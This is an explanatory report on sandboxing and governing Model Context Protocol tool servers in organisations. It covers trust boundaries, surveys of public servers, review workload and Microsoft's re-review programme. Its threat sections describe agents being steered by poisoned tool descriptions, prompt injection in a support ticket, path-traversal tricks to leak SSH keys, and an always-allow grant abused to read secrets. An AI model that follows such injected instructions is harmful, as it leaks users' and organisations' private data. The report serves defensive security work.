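# Sandboxing and governing large numbers of AI tool servers inside an organisation

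## AI tool servers and the means of containing them

A tool server is a program that offers an AI agent functions it can call, such as searching a database, reading a file or sending an email. The agent itself is a language model inside an application that lets it take actions as well as write text. Most tool servers now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. Before it, a developer who wanted to connect several models to several data sources had to write a connector for each pair, which Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, call the M × N integration problem. With a shared protocol each source needs one server, and any application that has a client for the protocol can use it. By July 2026 developers were downloading the main software libraries for it almost half a billion times a month,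 according to the release announcement of the Model Context Protocol (2026) project. (Downloads are not deployments, since automated builds fetch the same library over and over.)

A large organisation may run hundreds of AI tool servers. Many hold credentials for company systems, and all send text to a model that may act on it. Containment relies on two old ideas from computer security, least privilege and sandboxing. Least privilege means that a program or user gets only the permissions its task needs. A sandbox is an environment that limits the files, network addresses and system functions a program can reach.

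### The path of one request

Suppose an employee asks an assistant which customers have overdue invoices. The Model Context Protocol calls the application the employee types into the host, and the host runs one client for each tool server. The protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for security policy and for the user's consent.

1. The client asks the invoice server for its tools. The server returns a list in which each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which is a formal statement of the inputs it accepts. The host places these in the model's context, the text the model reads before it answers. **Untrusted text** can enter here, because whoever wrote the server wrote the descriptions.
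2. The model reads the question alongside the descriptions and picks a tool, say `find_invoices`, with the argument "overdue". It has no connection of its own to the server. It produces a structured request, which the host can show to the user, check against a policy or refuse.
3. The client sends the call. If the server is remote and uses authorisation, the client attaches an access token, a credential that proves what its holder may do. This is the **first credential** on the path.
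4. The server checks the token and queries the company database with a **second credential**, which it holds itself. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) forbids a server to accept a token meant for some other service, or to pass such a token along.
5. The database returns rows, and the server sends them back as a tool result. **Untrusted text** can enter again at this point, since a row may contain a note that a customer typed into a web form.
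6. The client hands the result to the model, which writes its answer or calls another tool, perhaps on a different server, with everything it has just read still in its context.

Schneider, in an essay on why MCP security is different, draws three trust boundaries across this path: between user and client, between client and tool servers, and between tool servers and the systems behind them. Tool descriptions cross the second boundary, and misused tokens cross the third. The protocol's designers intended that no server should read the whole conversation or see into another server. But the model reads every server's output, so data and instructions can still pass from one server to another through it.

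### Local and remote servers

A local server runs on the user's own machine. The client starts it as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output, the basic text channels between programs. The protocol's token rules do not cover local servers, which take their credentials from their environment on the machine. Unless restricted, a local server also has the client's privileges. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* illustrates the danger with a one-line startup command that runs a package and then sends the user's private SSH key, a login credential for other machines, to an outside address.

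A remote server is a separate process that many clients reach over a network. It cannot read files on the employee's laptop, but one flaw in it can affect all its users. If another company operates it, the customer can neither confine it nor see when its code changes. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), a white paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, describes the all-local arrangement as suitable for development and personal use, but still recommends a sandbox.

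### What the protocol leaves to implementers

MCP's maintainers wanted servers to be very easy to build, and the protocol gives few guarantees. In the overview of the November 2025 version, the Model Context Protocol (2025) project acknowledged that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and left enforcement to developers.

Authorisation is still optional in the current version of the specification. A remote server that adopts it must check the token on every request, but the specification does not set how long a token lasts or when it must be replaced. The US National Security Agency reviewed the earlier version in its May 2026 guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. It reported that many implementations omit authentication entirely, and that those that include it often do not distinguish permission to read data from permission to delete it.

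Isolation is also recommended rather than required. The project's security guidance uses "should", not "must", for running local servers in a sandbox with minimal default privileges, so a client that gives every local server the user's full privileges still conforms to the specification.

The NSA found that many implementations keep no logs or record only minimal operational data. The latest version of the protocol does not fill that gap. According to its list of changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the maintainers have deprecated the protocol's own logging feature and point developers to OpenTelemetry, a common standard for recording what software does. They have also documented where in a request a trace identifier belongs. A company can use this identifier to link an agent's call to the database query that followed, provided every component on the way passes it on.

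The specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, and Gaire and colleagues describe this approval step as the primary defence, and often the only one. It is a weak defence because host applications generally let users switch off the confirmation prompt, as the Coalition for Secure AI points out, and people who see too many prompts begin to approve them without reading them.

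### Stateless requests and gateways

A gateway is a service between agents and tool servers that authenticates callers and authorises, routes and logs their calls. It lets an organisation do centrally what the protocol otherwise leaves to each server. The current specification, version 2026-07-28, makes gateways easier to build.

Earlier versions opened each connection with a handshake, and remote servers could then link a client's requests with a session identifier. A company that ran several copies of such a server had to send each client to the same copy every time or give all the copies a shared store of sessions. A gateway had to parse the message to learn which tool an agent was calling. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project listed all three burdens when it published the release candidate. Now each request is self-contained, so any copy of the server can answer it. Two HTTP headers,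 short labelled fields ahead of the message body, carry the type of request and the name of the tool. For the invoice question they would read `Mcp-Method: tools/call` and `Mcp-Name: find_invoices`. Google, whose engineers helped design the headers, says gateways can use them to route, limit and audit calls without reading the body.

An attacker could put a harmless tool name in the header and a dangerous one in the body. The Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires the server to reject any request in which the two differ. A gateway that reads only headers therefore depends on every server behind it to compare them, and a carelessly written server may not. Headers also give the gateway little information to base a decision on, since the tool name `execute_sql` is the same for a query that reads a table and one that deletes it. Server developers can mark single arguments,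 such as a region, for copying into headers, but the specification advises against this for passwords and personal data because every intermediary could then read them. A gateway still has to parse the body to apply rules about the content of a call.

A server's tool list may vary with the caller's token but no longer with the connection. Each list comes with a time limit for reuse and a label indicating whether shared intermediaries may store it. A gateway can cache these lists and show agents only the tools their users may call.

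The end of sessions also moved some work onto developers. A server that must remember something between calls, such as an open database transaction, now issues an identifier, called a handle, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. Anyone who obtains the handle could interfere with the transaction unless the server checks on every call that the handle belongs to the caller. Researchers at the security company Akamai say the release eliminates session hijacking at the protocol level, but warn that it leaves developers to build the critical boundaries themselves.

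### Four threats

**A malicious server.** An attacker can write a server and persuade an employee to install it, for instance by giving it a name similar to a trusted server's. If the server is local, its code runs on the employee's machine. Even a server with no useful access of its own can do harm through its tool descriptions. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious server to an agent that also used a trusted WhatsApp server. The malicious server's tool descriptions caused the client to expose the user's WhatsApp messages without notifying the user or getting approval.

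A well-meaning developer can still produce a vulnerable server. In May 2025 a flaw in how Asana, a maker of work-management software, separated its customers let data cross between organisations and affected up to 1,000 of them, according to the Coalition for Secure AI. Other servers mishandle consent. Some connect their clients to another company's service and use one fixed identity there for all of them. When a user first consents, the service sets a browser cookie to remember it. An attacker can then register a client with the server and send the user a link. If the user clicks it, the service finds the cookie and skips the consent page, and the authorisation code goes to the attacker, who can exchange it for access in the user's name. Security engineers call this a confused deputy. The Model Context Protocol guidance requires such servers to ask for consent separately for each client.

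**A server that changes after approval.** Drift is a change in a server's code, tools or descriptions after someone approved it. The malicious server in the WhatsApp demonstration advertised a harmless instruction at installation and switched to a hostile one after its second use. The protocol allows tool lists to change, and recommends that servers which support change notices send one to clients that subscribe. No one has to approve the change, and a hostile server can omit the notice. The operator of a remote server can also change its code without changing its descriptions, so comparing descriptions would not reveal the change. Drift can also happen without an attacker. The NSA observes that a series of small improvements can give a once harmless service access to sensitive resources without triggering any review.

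**Prompt injection through an uncompromised server.** Prompt injection is text in a document, tool description or tool result that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In a case the Coalition for Secure AI cites, researchers showed that text in a customer support ticket could lead a coding assistant such as Cursor to expose private tables through a server with direct access to a Supabase database. In such an attack, the server can work as its developer intended and receive a well-formed call from a client with valid credentials. The fault lies in why the model made the call, which neither the server nor the database can detect.

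### Where a control can sit

An organisation can place controls at six points. None of them covers all four threats.

| Place | Malicious server | Vulnerable honest server | Change after approval | Prompt injection through an honest server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | Keeps it out, if review detects it | Keeps out known flaws | Only with repeated checks | Little effect |
| Gateway | Blocks unlisted servers | Limits who can call it | Can compare descriptions with the approved ones | Can refuse listed kinds of call |
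| Identity and tokens | Limit what it can reach | Limit the damage | Limit what it can reach | Limit what the call can touch |
| Sandbox | Confines its code | Confines an exploited server | Confines the new code | Little effect |
| Network | Blocks unapproved destinations | Blocks unapproved destinations | Blocks unapproved destinations | Fails if the data leaves through an approved service |
| Session data | Can keep private data from it | Little effect | Can keep private data from it | Can break the chain of calls |

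A registry lists the tool servers an organisation knows about or has approved, with their owners and permissions. It is used at admission, when a person or a scanner examines the server. The Coalition for Secure AI advises organisations to store a cryptographic hash of each approved package, a fingerprint that no longer matches if the file changes. Checking the hash reveals changes to software the organisation installs itself, but not to a remote server that someone else runs. A registry also can't block unregistered servers, which are used without the organisation's approval or knowledge, unless another control refuses connections to them.

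The gateway can be that control, but only for traffic that passes through it. A local server that communicates with its client over standard input and output sends nothing across the network for a gateway to inspect. A gateway in front of a server also does not monitor what the server does afterwards with its own database credential.

An organisation can apply least privilege through identities and tokens. If the invoice server's database credential allows only reading, an injected instruction to delete records fails, though one to read every invoice may succeed. The GitHub server illustrates the risk of broad permissions. According to the NSA, its users gave it blanket access to act for them, and malicious or compromised tools could copy private code into public repositories. The protocol's guidance is to start with low-risk permissions and add more when an operation needs them. However,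 if a server does not specify which permissions a request requires, the protocol's default is for the client to ask for every permission the server lists.

Sandboxes work without anyone knowing in advance which servers are hostile. They put the same limits on malicious code, a legitimate server under an attacker's control, and an update no one reviewed. Their strength varies, and the Coalition for Secure AI warns against treating ordinary containers, the usual packaging for servers, as a strong boundary. Sandboxes cover only servers that the organisation runs itself, and an attacker who controls a sandboxed server can still use it to do anything its normal work requires.

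Outbound network filtering blocks a server from connecting to any address not on an approved list. This would stop a startup command from posting an SSH key to an unlisted site, but an agent could still publish private code on GitHub if GitHub is on the list.

The last point is the data that passes through a session, meaning everything one agent reads and sends during a task. In a March 2026 post on tool labels, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project argued that risk depends on the whole session, because users routinely combine tools from several servers. The post quotes a newsletter reader's proposal to label each tool by whether it reads private data, is exposed to untrusted content or can send data out, and to prevent a session from combining all three once untrusted text has reached it. Such a rule could have interrupted the theft from the support database, even though none of the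 servers involved was malicious. However, the rule depends on accurate labels, and under the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) a client must treat a server's descriptions of its tools' behaviour as untrusted unless it already trusts the server.

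## Surveys of public tool servers and the cost of reviewing each one

A registry keeps bad servers out only if someone reviews each one and reviews it again when it changes. Three surveys from the second half of 2026 give an idea of how much work that would be. They cover public servers, many of which no company would choose, so they describe the servers available to an organisation, not the ones it already runs.

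### Where the servers are

OX Security, which sells software security tools, published a report in September 2026 on 15,465 entries from public registries. It reduced the entries to 5,095 distinct hostnames and looked up the address of each. *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that nearly 16% of the hostnames resolved to addresses outside the United States and over 2% no longer resolved.

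*Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), an article in The Hacker News by OX's research team lead, breaks these figures down. Of the roughly 800 hostnames outside the US, 19 were in China and 18 in Russia. About 23 hostnames belonged to consumer tunnelling services, which let someone publish a server from a laptop at home. Six of the dead hostnames were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. The buyer would receive requests from every agent still configured to call the old server.

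The count of six expired domains is the smallest of these figures but probably the most useful, because anyone could take over a server's address by buying its domain. The 16% is harder to interpret, because which servers count as foreign depends on where the company is, and a server in Virginia is foreign to a German company. An address also shows only where a request first arrives, and the operator can forward the data anywhere or move the server at any time. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, found that 4.2% of registry servers with more than one version had switched to a different host while keeping their registry name. Installed clients get no notice of the switch through the protocol. OX did not test the servers' code for this survey. Accounts of the survey also differ on how many registries it covered. Muncaster names three, and the research lead says five.

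Most registries do not review servers for their users. OX Security reports that 9 of 11 marketplaces accepted a malicious test server without review, and that only GitHub's managed registry blocked it. Even a careful reading of a remote server's public repository may not help, because the operator can run different code.

### How many servers disappear

For *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested live servers, collecting candidate addresses from eleven sources, including certificate logs, package registries and internet scanners, and sending each one the protocol's opening handshake. Four runs in July 2026 confirmed 640 distinct servers. Padilla then ran a suite of 34 test modules on 414 of them, checked the serious findings by hand and filed 68 security advisories. One server inserted search terms directly into a database query. Another would fetch any address it was given, including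 the internal one from which cloud machines get their credentials.

Padilla's most quoted figure is that 91.8% of the audited servers lacked OAuth, the authorisation standard that MCP uses. Some of these servers require a fixed token or an API key instead, so the share open to anyone is smaller. In the only run that measured that share, 106 of 464 servers (23%) exposed tools without requiring a credential.

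Turnover is the most important finding for review. Of the 464 servers Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 were missing on 24 July. If 42% of servers really disappeared every three days, reviewers could not keep an approved list up to date.

Much of that loss is probably scanning error. If 193 servers had really disappeared and the population had stayed about the same size, about 193 new ones would have appeared. The run on 24 July found only 25, although the list of candidate addresses had grown from 3,948 to 4,110. The number of confirmed servers went from 72 to 140 to 464 to 296 in nine days. The first run used fewer sources, but such large swings suggest that the scanner's coverage varied between runs. Padilla attributes the losses to short-lived deployments, with causes including restarting web hosts and developers' laptops going offline, but servers lost for those reasons may be back the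 next day.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, used a design better suited to the question. They drew 1,000 remote servers at random from the official registry and contacted the same addresses on 24 October and 24 November. They could not reach 40 servers in October and 119 in November. One host accounted for 47 of the November failures, and 6 of the 40 servers unreachable in October answered in some form a month later. Of the servers that had responded in October, 8.9% were unreachable in November, or 4.2% excluding that host. Wang and colleagues counted a server that demanded a login as reachable, whereas Padilla's scanner would have dropped it, so the two rates do not measure quite the same thing, but the gap between them is far too large for this difference to explain.

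A third measurement, from *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), falls in between. They checked 1,869 servers on the hosting platform Smithery every week and found that the working share fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks, a net loss of about 12% a month. They attribute most of the loss to failed deployments. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) found that 37.5% of a random sample of local servers did not start, and cites Padilla's three-day figure as support. However, a package can fail to start just because it needs an account or an unusual runtime.

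It seems a reasonable working estimate that 4% to 12% of listed remote servers stop working each month. If an organisation had 500 approved servers that failed at this rate, it would lose 20 to 60 of them a month. It could not rely on the registry to identify them, because 78 of the 86 servers in Wang and colleagues' sample that stopped giving usable answers were still listed at the same address.

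### What automated analysis can reach

In *My Credentials, Please*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) catalogued 21,097 servers from nine registries and looked for tools that do not check the file paths they receive. If such a tool runs on an unconfined local server, text planted by an attacker can lead the agent to ask for a file the tool was not meant to read, and the server will read it.

Git tracks versions of the files in a project folder, called a repository. Anthropic's own Git server had a flaw in its `git_add` tool, which marks files for the next saved version. The tool did not check that the files were inside the repository, so an attacker could steer an agent into adding the user's SSH key through a path that led outside it. Another ordinary tool, `git_diff_staged`, would then show the key's contents to the model. Anthropic has since fixed this. A related attack used the `git_init`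 tool to turn the folder that holds the SSH keys into a repository, so that later calls could reach the keys without leaving the repository. Anthropic removed that tool.

Most of the catalogue never reached the analysis:

| Stage | Servers | Share of catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Listed in the nine registries | 21,097 | 100% |
| Open source | 17,919 | 85% |
| Local, code available, not a fork or archived | 7,222 | 34% |
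| Started and returned a list of tools | 4,806 | 23% |
| Gave results in the code analysis | 4,292 | 20% |
| Flagged for a possible flaw | 2,818 | 13% |

So the pipeline gave no code-analysis result for about 16,800 servers, or 80%. Some of these gaps matter less, because a fork may be a near copy of a server that the team did test. But outsiders can't read the running code of closed-source servers or remote services, and neither can a company that connects to them. Whether a local server started depended heavily on its programming language. Of those written in Python, 86% started, compared with 12% of those in Rust.

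Huang and colleagues then tried to confirm selected candidates by running them. They placed a fake credential outside the folder a tool should need and a harmless file inside it. They counted a candidate as confirmed only if a malicious request leaked the credential without a sandbox, a normal request worked inside a sandbox, and the same malicious request leaked nothing inside the sandbox. They confirmed 150 cases, 144 of which needed only a plain path.

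Neither the 150 tools nor the 2,818 flags can be converted into a rate for the ecosystem. The 150 are tools paired with a sandbox policy, not servers, and the team chose which candidates to test. Each flag marks only a possible flaw. A language model partly determined the boundary between proper and improper access, and Huang and colleagues did not measure how often it drew that boundary correctly.

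### Substitutes for reading the code

People will still be needed to review servers if better scanners mainly produce longer lists of things to check. *Hunt Them All*, from the security company Trend Micro, describes an AI agent that searched the code of about 19,000 servers and reported 17,558 vulnerabilities. A second agent removed obvious hallucinations, leaving just over 15,000. A third agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, checked a random sample of 2,287 and kept 438, which people then reviewed by hand. At the same rate, the full 15,000 would leave about 2,900 for human review. Haiku 4.5 is an older, small model, and current ones would probably sort the list better.

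Scanners also disagree about how many servers are risky. *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) cites a July 2026 study in which existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky, a share so high that the warning is of little use to a reviewer. Schipper's own scanner put 63% of servers in its lowest risk band.

Tool descriptions are quicker to read than code, but they contain little about security. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,856 tools from 100 popular servers for *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*. About 65% of the descriptions gave only the tool's basic function, and 7% mentioned any security restriction.

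Reviewers also cannot rely on public lists of known vulnerabilities, because when a search finds nothing, it is usually because nobody has looked for flaws. He, Patel and Wang (2026), in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, searched the main public database through February 2026 and got 119 records, many of them about chips or Linux drivers that share the abbreviation MCP. Only 24 were confirmed flaws in MCP software, and 11 of those were in servers. Shi and colleagues ran a similar search in the same month and counted 35 in open-source servers, so deciding which records to include takes judgement. Padilla alone filed 68 advisories in about ten weeks.

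### Hours of review per month

The work of keeping approvals current is roughly:

hours per month = servers × material changes per server per month × hours per review

A material change is one that could alter what a server does or what the model reads. If an organisation has 500 servers, each with two material changes a month, and each review takes one hour, reviews take 1,000 hours a month. At 160 working hours per person per month, that is full-time work for about six people. The inputs are all assumptions, and the result is very sensitive to them.

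The figure of two changes a month is probably too high for a typical public server. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, reconstructed 120 snapshots of the official registry over 89 days, covering 19,099 servers. On a median day 1.47% of entries changed, or about 0.44 changes per server per month. But an entry holds little more than a version number, an address and a description of at most 100 characters, so this measure counts trivial releases and misses changes to a server's tools that leave its entry untouched.

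Counting software releases gives a higher figure. Liu and colleagues traced 515 server packages through 9,273 versions, an average of 18 each. MCP was 20 months old when their paper appeared, so each package averaged at least about 0.9 releases a month. Not every release is material, but many must be, because 54.6% of the tools in the first versions had been modified or dropped by the latest.

Version numbers also miss some changes. *ProbeID* (2026) reports that, of 59 tools tested on 16 servers, seven gave different answers to the same requests while every recorded server version stayed the same. Some of these differences are harmless, since one of the tools returns a reading of current conditions, which is expected to vary.

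An hour per review may not be enough. In the `git_add` case, the relevant server code was two lines long, and those lines called a separate library that lacked the path check. A reviewer who read only the server's own code could easily have approved it.

| Servers | Changes per server per month | Hours per review | Hours per month | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 | 1 | 1,000 | 6.3 |
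| 500 | 2 | 4 | 4,000 | 25 |
| 500 | 2 | 0.25 | 250 | 1.6 |
| 500 | 0.9 | 1 | 450 | 2.8 |
| 500 | 0.44 | 1 | 220 | 1.4 |
| 5,000 | 0.44 | 1 | 2,200 | 14 |

The formula leaves out the first review of each server. If each took an assumed four hours, 500 servers would take 2,000 hours before the monthly work began, and every replacement for a dead server would add four more. The formula also counts servers one at a time, although tools that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. Reviewing the code also does not determine who may call a server or with how much authority.

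An organisation can sharply cut its total review time by reviewing in batches, because changes are concentrated in a few servers. Bharti found that 75% of entries never changed in 89 days and that the busiest 5% produced 61% of all changes. Within any 30 days, only about 12% of servers changed. A team with 500 servers that reviewed the changed ones once a month would therefore review 60 of them, and spend 60 hours instead of 220. However, a hostile update could run for up to a month before anyone looked at it.

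Bharti found that watching only the servers with a history of changing works poorly. Rechecking the 5% of servers with the most past changes caught only about a fifth of the existing servers whose descriptions later changed, and about a tenth of all servers whose descriptions changed. Roughly half of the changes came from newly added servers, which had no history. New entries also changed at least three times as often in their first week as in their tenth. Bharti recommends rechecking a description as soon as its hash changes, with a periodic sweep of the whole catalogue. Microsoft also triggers re-reviews automatically.

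### Why approving each call does not fill the gap

If nobody can review every server in advance, the user could instead approve each call as it happens. OX tested this with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running the small model Haiku 3.5. According to Muncaster, a malicious server first requested access to a harmless file, and the user chose "always allow". The server then requested sensitive files, including `.env`, where developers commonly keep passwords and keys, and got them without the user seeing another prompt.

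Anthropic replied, in OX's paraphrase, that this is the documented behaviour once a user has granted always-allow. It added that the model's ability to spot malicious content is "a best-effort heuristic, not a security boundary".

The user did grant a standing permission, and software that kept asking would ignore that choice. But the user was thinking of one harmless file and ended up authorising access to the passwords. Haiku 3.5 is several generations old, and a current model might well have refused the second request, but Anthropic's reply is a good reason not to rely on a refusal.

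Removing the always-allow option would bring back the stream of prompts that people approve without reading. It would also leave a deeper problem, which Huang and colleagues describe. The prompt shows a tool's name and arguments, but approving the call does not limit what the server process can then do with the user's file permissions. Someone who approves `git_add` on a project folder cannot tell from the prompt whether the server checks its paths. The prompt offers even less protection against a malicious local server, because the server's code is already running and can read files without waiting for a tool call.

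### Reviewing by risk

One objection to these calculations is that no organisation needs to review the whole public ecosystem. It can choose a limited number of well-maintained servers, many of them from vendors it already deals with, write others itself, and focus its reviewers' time where a mistake would do the most harm. It would never consider the dead hostnames and hobby projects included in the surveys.

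This is largely right, and it greatly reduces the time needed for review. If 50 of the 500 servers can run commands or write to important systems, and each changes twice a month, spending two hours on every change takes 200 hours a month. The other 450 could be checked once a quarter, for half an hour each, and only if they have changed. About 19% of Bharti's entries changed within 89 days, and at that rate these checks would add about 14 hours a month. The total is about 214 hours a month, which is work for between one and two people instead of six.

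The saving depends on putting servers in the right group, and a server's stated purpose is a poor guide to which group that is. Huang and colleagues found that 787 of the 4,806 servers they could start (16.4%) had some ability to handle files despite being in a different category. Many have a legitimate reason, such as saving their own settings, but a reviewer who sorted by category would miss them all. Shi and colleagues found web, database, file and terminal access spread across many kinds of application. Under this scheme, changes to a low-risk server's descriptions might go unread for three months, long enough for a switch like the one in the WhatsApp demonstration.

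Sorting servers by what their processes can reach is safer. If a sandbox confines a server to one folder and one network address, a missing path check can expose only that folder, and a reviewer can put the server in the low-risk group without trusting its description or its developer. Huang and colleagues confirmed 150 cases in which a sandbox stopped a leak while a normal request still worked. They counted only cases that met both conditions, so the result does not show how often a sandbox would break a legitimate server.

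## Microsoft: an inventory, approved contracts and automatic re-review

Even with good sandboxes, an organisation has to know which servers it has and notice when they change. Microsoft keeps one inventory, records what reviewers approved for each server, and sends a server back for review when its tool descriptions no longer match that record. The company's IT and security departments run this programme for Microsoft's own agents. Microsoft described it in February 2026 in *Protecting AI conversations at Microsoft with Model Context Protocol security and governance*, which reports faster reviews and fewer unregistered servers but contains no measurements. It also shifts between describing what Microsoft does and what it plans to do.

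### One inventory from several sources

A developer may run a server on a laptop, where the gateway never sees it, and another server may exist only as code that a team has not yet released. Microsoft therefore aims to combine several kinds of evidence:

- Security software on laptops and workstations detects servers that developers are running locally.
- Code repositories and build pipelines reveal servers before their teams release them.
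- Code editors hold a list of installed extensions and configured server addresses.
- The gateway and the registries show which servers have approval to handle business data.
- Low-code tools, in which staff assemble agents with little programming, show which connectors people use and where those connectors lead.

The same server can appear in several of these places under different names. Microsoft matches the records using stable identifiers for servers, tools and owners, but does not explain how it constructs the identifiers. *Going Deeper* (Trent, 2026) recommends identifying a remote server by its web address, and a local one by the command that starts it plus the package name or file path. If a laptop's settings list `invoices` and the gateway lists `finance-lookup`, but both lead to the same address, they become one record. A server that moves to a new address would then appear as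 a new server, which is probably the safer mistake because someone has to review it.

Trent also describes an organisation without this matching, where a Microsoft administration page listed 122 MCP connections and a security dashboard listed 5 MCP servers. Both numbers could be right. The administration page counted the connectors available to Copilot, including many that Microsoft enables by default and that few people may use. The dashboard counted only servers that Microsoft's Defender security software had detected and classified. Neither was a full inventory, and Trent advises including everything that appears in any source instead of waiting for the sources to agree.

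Microsoft then gives each server an exposure score based on the data it touches, the permissions it requests, the outbound connections it may make and its change history. Servers with the highest scores go to the top of the review queue. A payroll server with write access and open internet access would come before one that reads a calendar of public holidays. Microsoft publishes no formula or weights. Bharti's results suggest that change history should have only a small weight.

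### Vetting one server

Suppose a finance team wants its agent to use a server that checks the bank details on suppliers' invoices. Microsoft describes four stages that the server goes through.

1. **The owner's declaration.** The owner lists the server's tools and actions, the data it reads or exports, how callers authenticate, where it runs and who is on call for it.
2. **Static checks.** Without running the server, Microsoft checks that its manifest, the file describing its tools, matches the declaration. The code must contain no credentials, its dependencies must be current, and the owner must supply a list of all the software components. Access tokens must be short-lived, and any action with side effects must require consent.
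3. **Tests as a client.** Microsoft connects to the server as an agent would and saves a snapshot of its tool descriptions to compare with the declaration. It looks for hidden instructions, confirms that destructive actions bring up a consent prompt, and verifies that the server can connect only to approved addresses.
4. **Approval.** Microsoft publishes the server only once the security, privacy and responsible-AI reviews are complete, the owner has prepared instructions for handling incidents, and the registry holds a fixed entry for the server.

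Microsoft calls the resulting record a contract. It covers what the server offers and what reviewers allowed it to do. *Enterprise Patterns & Lessons Learned*, Microsoft's guide for customers, includes a sample catalogue entry for a single tool. The entry lists the tool's version, description, sensitivity, permitted roles, known risks, approver, approval date and a quarterly review. Software can do much of the checking, and some organisations also sign their approvals cryptographically.

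A contract can be wrong from the start if the tool's description doesn't match its code. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues used a language model to compare the two in 2,214 public Python servers. They found mismatches in 1,907 of 19,200 tools (9.93%), and 35% of the servers had at least one. The most common fault was a description that promised more than the code could do, but about a quarter of the cases involved undisclosed side effects such as changing files or sending data elsewhere. The researchers checked 400 of the model's verdicts by hand. If the error rates in that sample hold for the whole set, the true number of mismatches is nearer 2,200.

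Microsoft's static check compares the manifest with the owner's declaration. If both contain the same mistake, the server passes this check and every later comparison with the contract.

### A changed description

In June, Microsoft (2026) described an attack pattern that fits the invoice example. A finance agent uses a third-party server to check suppliers' bank details. The server's developer later changes the tool's description but not its name or user-facing summary. The new description instructs the agent to summarise the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach the summary to its request, supposedly to help detect fraud.

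An analyst then asks a routine question about a supplier. The agent follows the hidden instruction, and the server returns a plausible answer while passing the invoice summary to the attacker. Each step uses access the agent already had. The protocol does not require a new approval, and *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of MCP threats from March, reports that clients did not alert users when a tool's definition changed.

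Under Microsoft's scheme, the client compares the description with the contract when it connects and finds the added text. In one version Microsoft gives, the client then blocks the call. In the other, it pauses only risky actions and notifies the owner, and the actions resume after a new review.

Microsoft's clients ask for consent before writes, deletions and configuration changes. If they used the same list to decide what to pause, the poisoned request in this attack would go through, because checking bank details looks like a harmless read.

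Blocking calls to the changed tool may not be enough either, because its description can still influence how an agent uses tools on other servers, as the WhatsApp demonstration showed. The safest response is to keep the new description out of the model's context until someone approves it, for instance by hiding the tool.

The client also has to repeat the comparison, because a check on first contact alone would miss later changes. Microsoft wrote its account before the protocol dropped its opening handshake, and clients now fetch a new tool list when the old one expires.

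Levert (2026) explains in *Dynamic Tool Discovery for MCP Plugins* that plugins for Microsoft 365 Copilot used to carry a fixed copy of a server's tool list, so a developer had to republish the agent to change it. Copilot can now load the current list while it runs. This saves developers work, but it removes the pause between a server's update and its use, so a contract check has to replace that pause.

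Comparing the live description avoids a weakness of central scanners, whose verdicts can apply to descriptions no longer in use. Bharti found this in 747 of 18,543 verdicts from a registry scanner. About half of the 747 were already out of date when issued, because the scanner was reading an old copy of the registry.

The number of re-reviews may be manageable. In the last month of Bharti's data, about 2 descriptions per 1,000 registry entries changed each day. At that rate, an organisation with 500 servers would have about 30 re-reviews a month, or 30 hours of work if each took an hour. The true number is probably higher, because the data covers registry summaries, not the descriptions that servers send to models. Microsoft says it wants to handle drift in minutes instead of days, but does not report how long a re-review takes now.

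### Logs, alerts and graded responses

Microsoft relies on logs to see how agents use a server after approval, because comparing descriptions does not show this. Each component copies the same trace identifier, called a correlation ID, into its own log so that the logs can be joined. In the invoice attack, an investigator could search for one ID and find the agent's choice of tool, the gateway's decision to allow the call and the server's record of the request. Without the ID, the investigator would have to match the records by time, which is unreliable when many agents are calling the same server.

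The sample log record in Microsoft's customer guide also includes the agent, the user, the tool and its version, the arguments, the size of the response and the tools the agent used just before. The guide tells customers never to log full prompts and to hash or redact customer numbers, although the sample shows a customer number in plain text. Redaction protects privacy, but in the invoice attack the stolen data is in the arguments, so an investigator with redacted logs might see only that the request was unusually large.

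Microsoft flags that kind of request, along with unusual tool choices, sudden increases in writes and bursts of traffic from new locations. The customer guide suggests thresholds including more than 100 calls an hour by one user, more than five failed authorisations an hour and exports larger than 10 megabytes. An agent on a long task could easily make more than 100 legitimate calls in an hour, so organisations would need to set their own limits.

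Even a very accurate alert produces a lot of work at this scale. Suppose agents make one million calls a month and the alert wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Nearly all the calls are harmless, so:

1,000,000 calls × 0.001 = 1,000 false alarms a month

That is about 33 a day. At ten minutes each, checking them would take 167 hours, slightly more than one person's working month. If 20 of the million calls belong to real attacks and the alert catches all of them, only 20 of the 1,020 alerts, or about 2%, would be real, and whoever checks them might soon stop taking them seriously. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, there would be 100 false alarms and about one alert in six would be real. Grouping alerts from the same task would also help, since one odd task can set off dozens.

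False alarms do less damage if the first response is mild. Microsoft can slow down a single client, or block a server's destructive actions while still allowing reads. For serious cases, it has shut-off switches in both the client and the gateway. Staff prepare and rehearse these responses. Blocking writes is a sensible first step when an agent seems to be damaging records, but it does little against data theft, because an attacker may need only read access.

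### What runs and what is planned

Microsoft uses phrases such as "goal state" and "working toward" for several important parts of the system.

| Part | Described as current practice | Described as a goal or recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Authenticates, limits and logs calls to remote servers | Covers every remote server |
| Inventory | Holds owners, exposure scores and last-seen dates | Gathers signals from laptops, repositories and editors |
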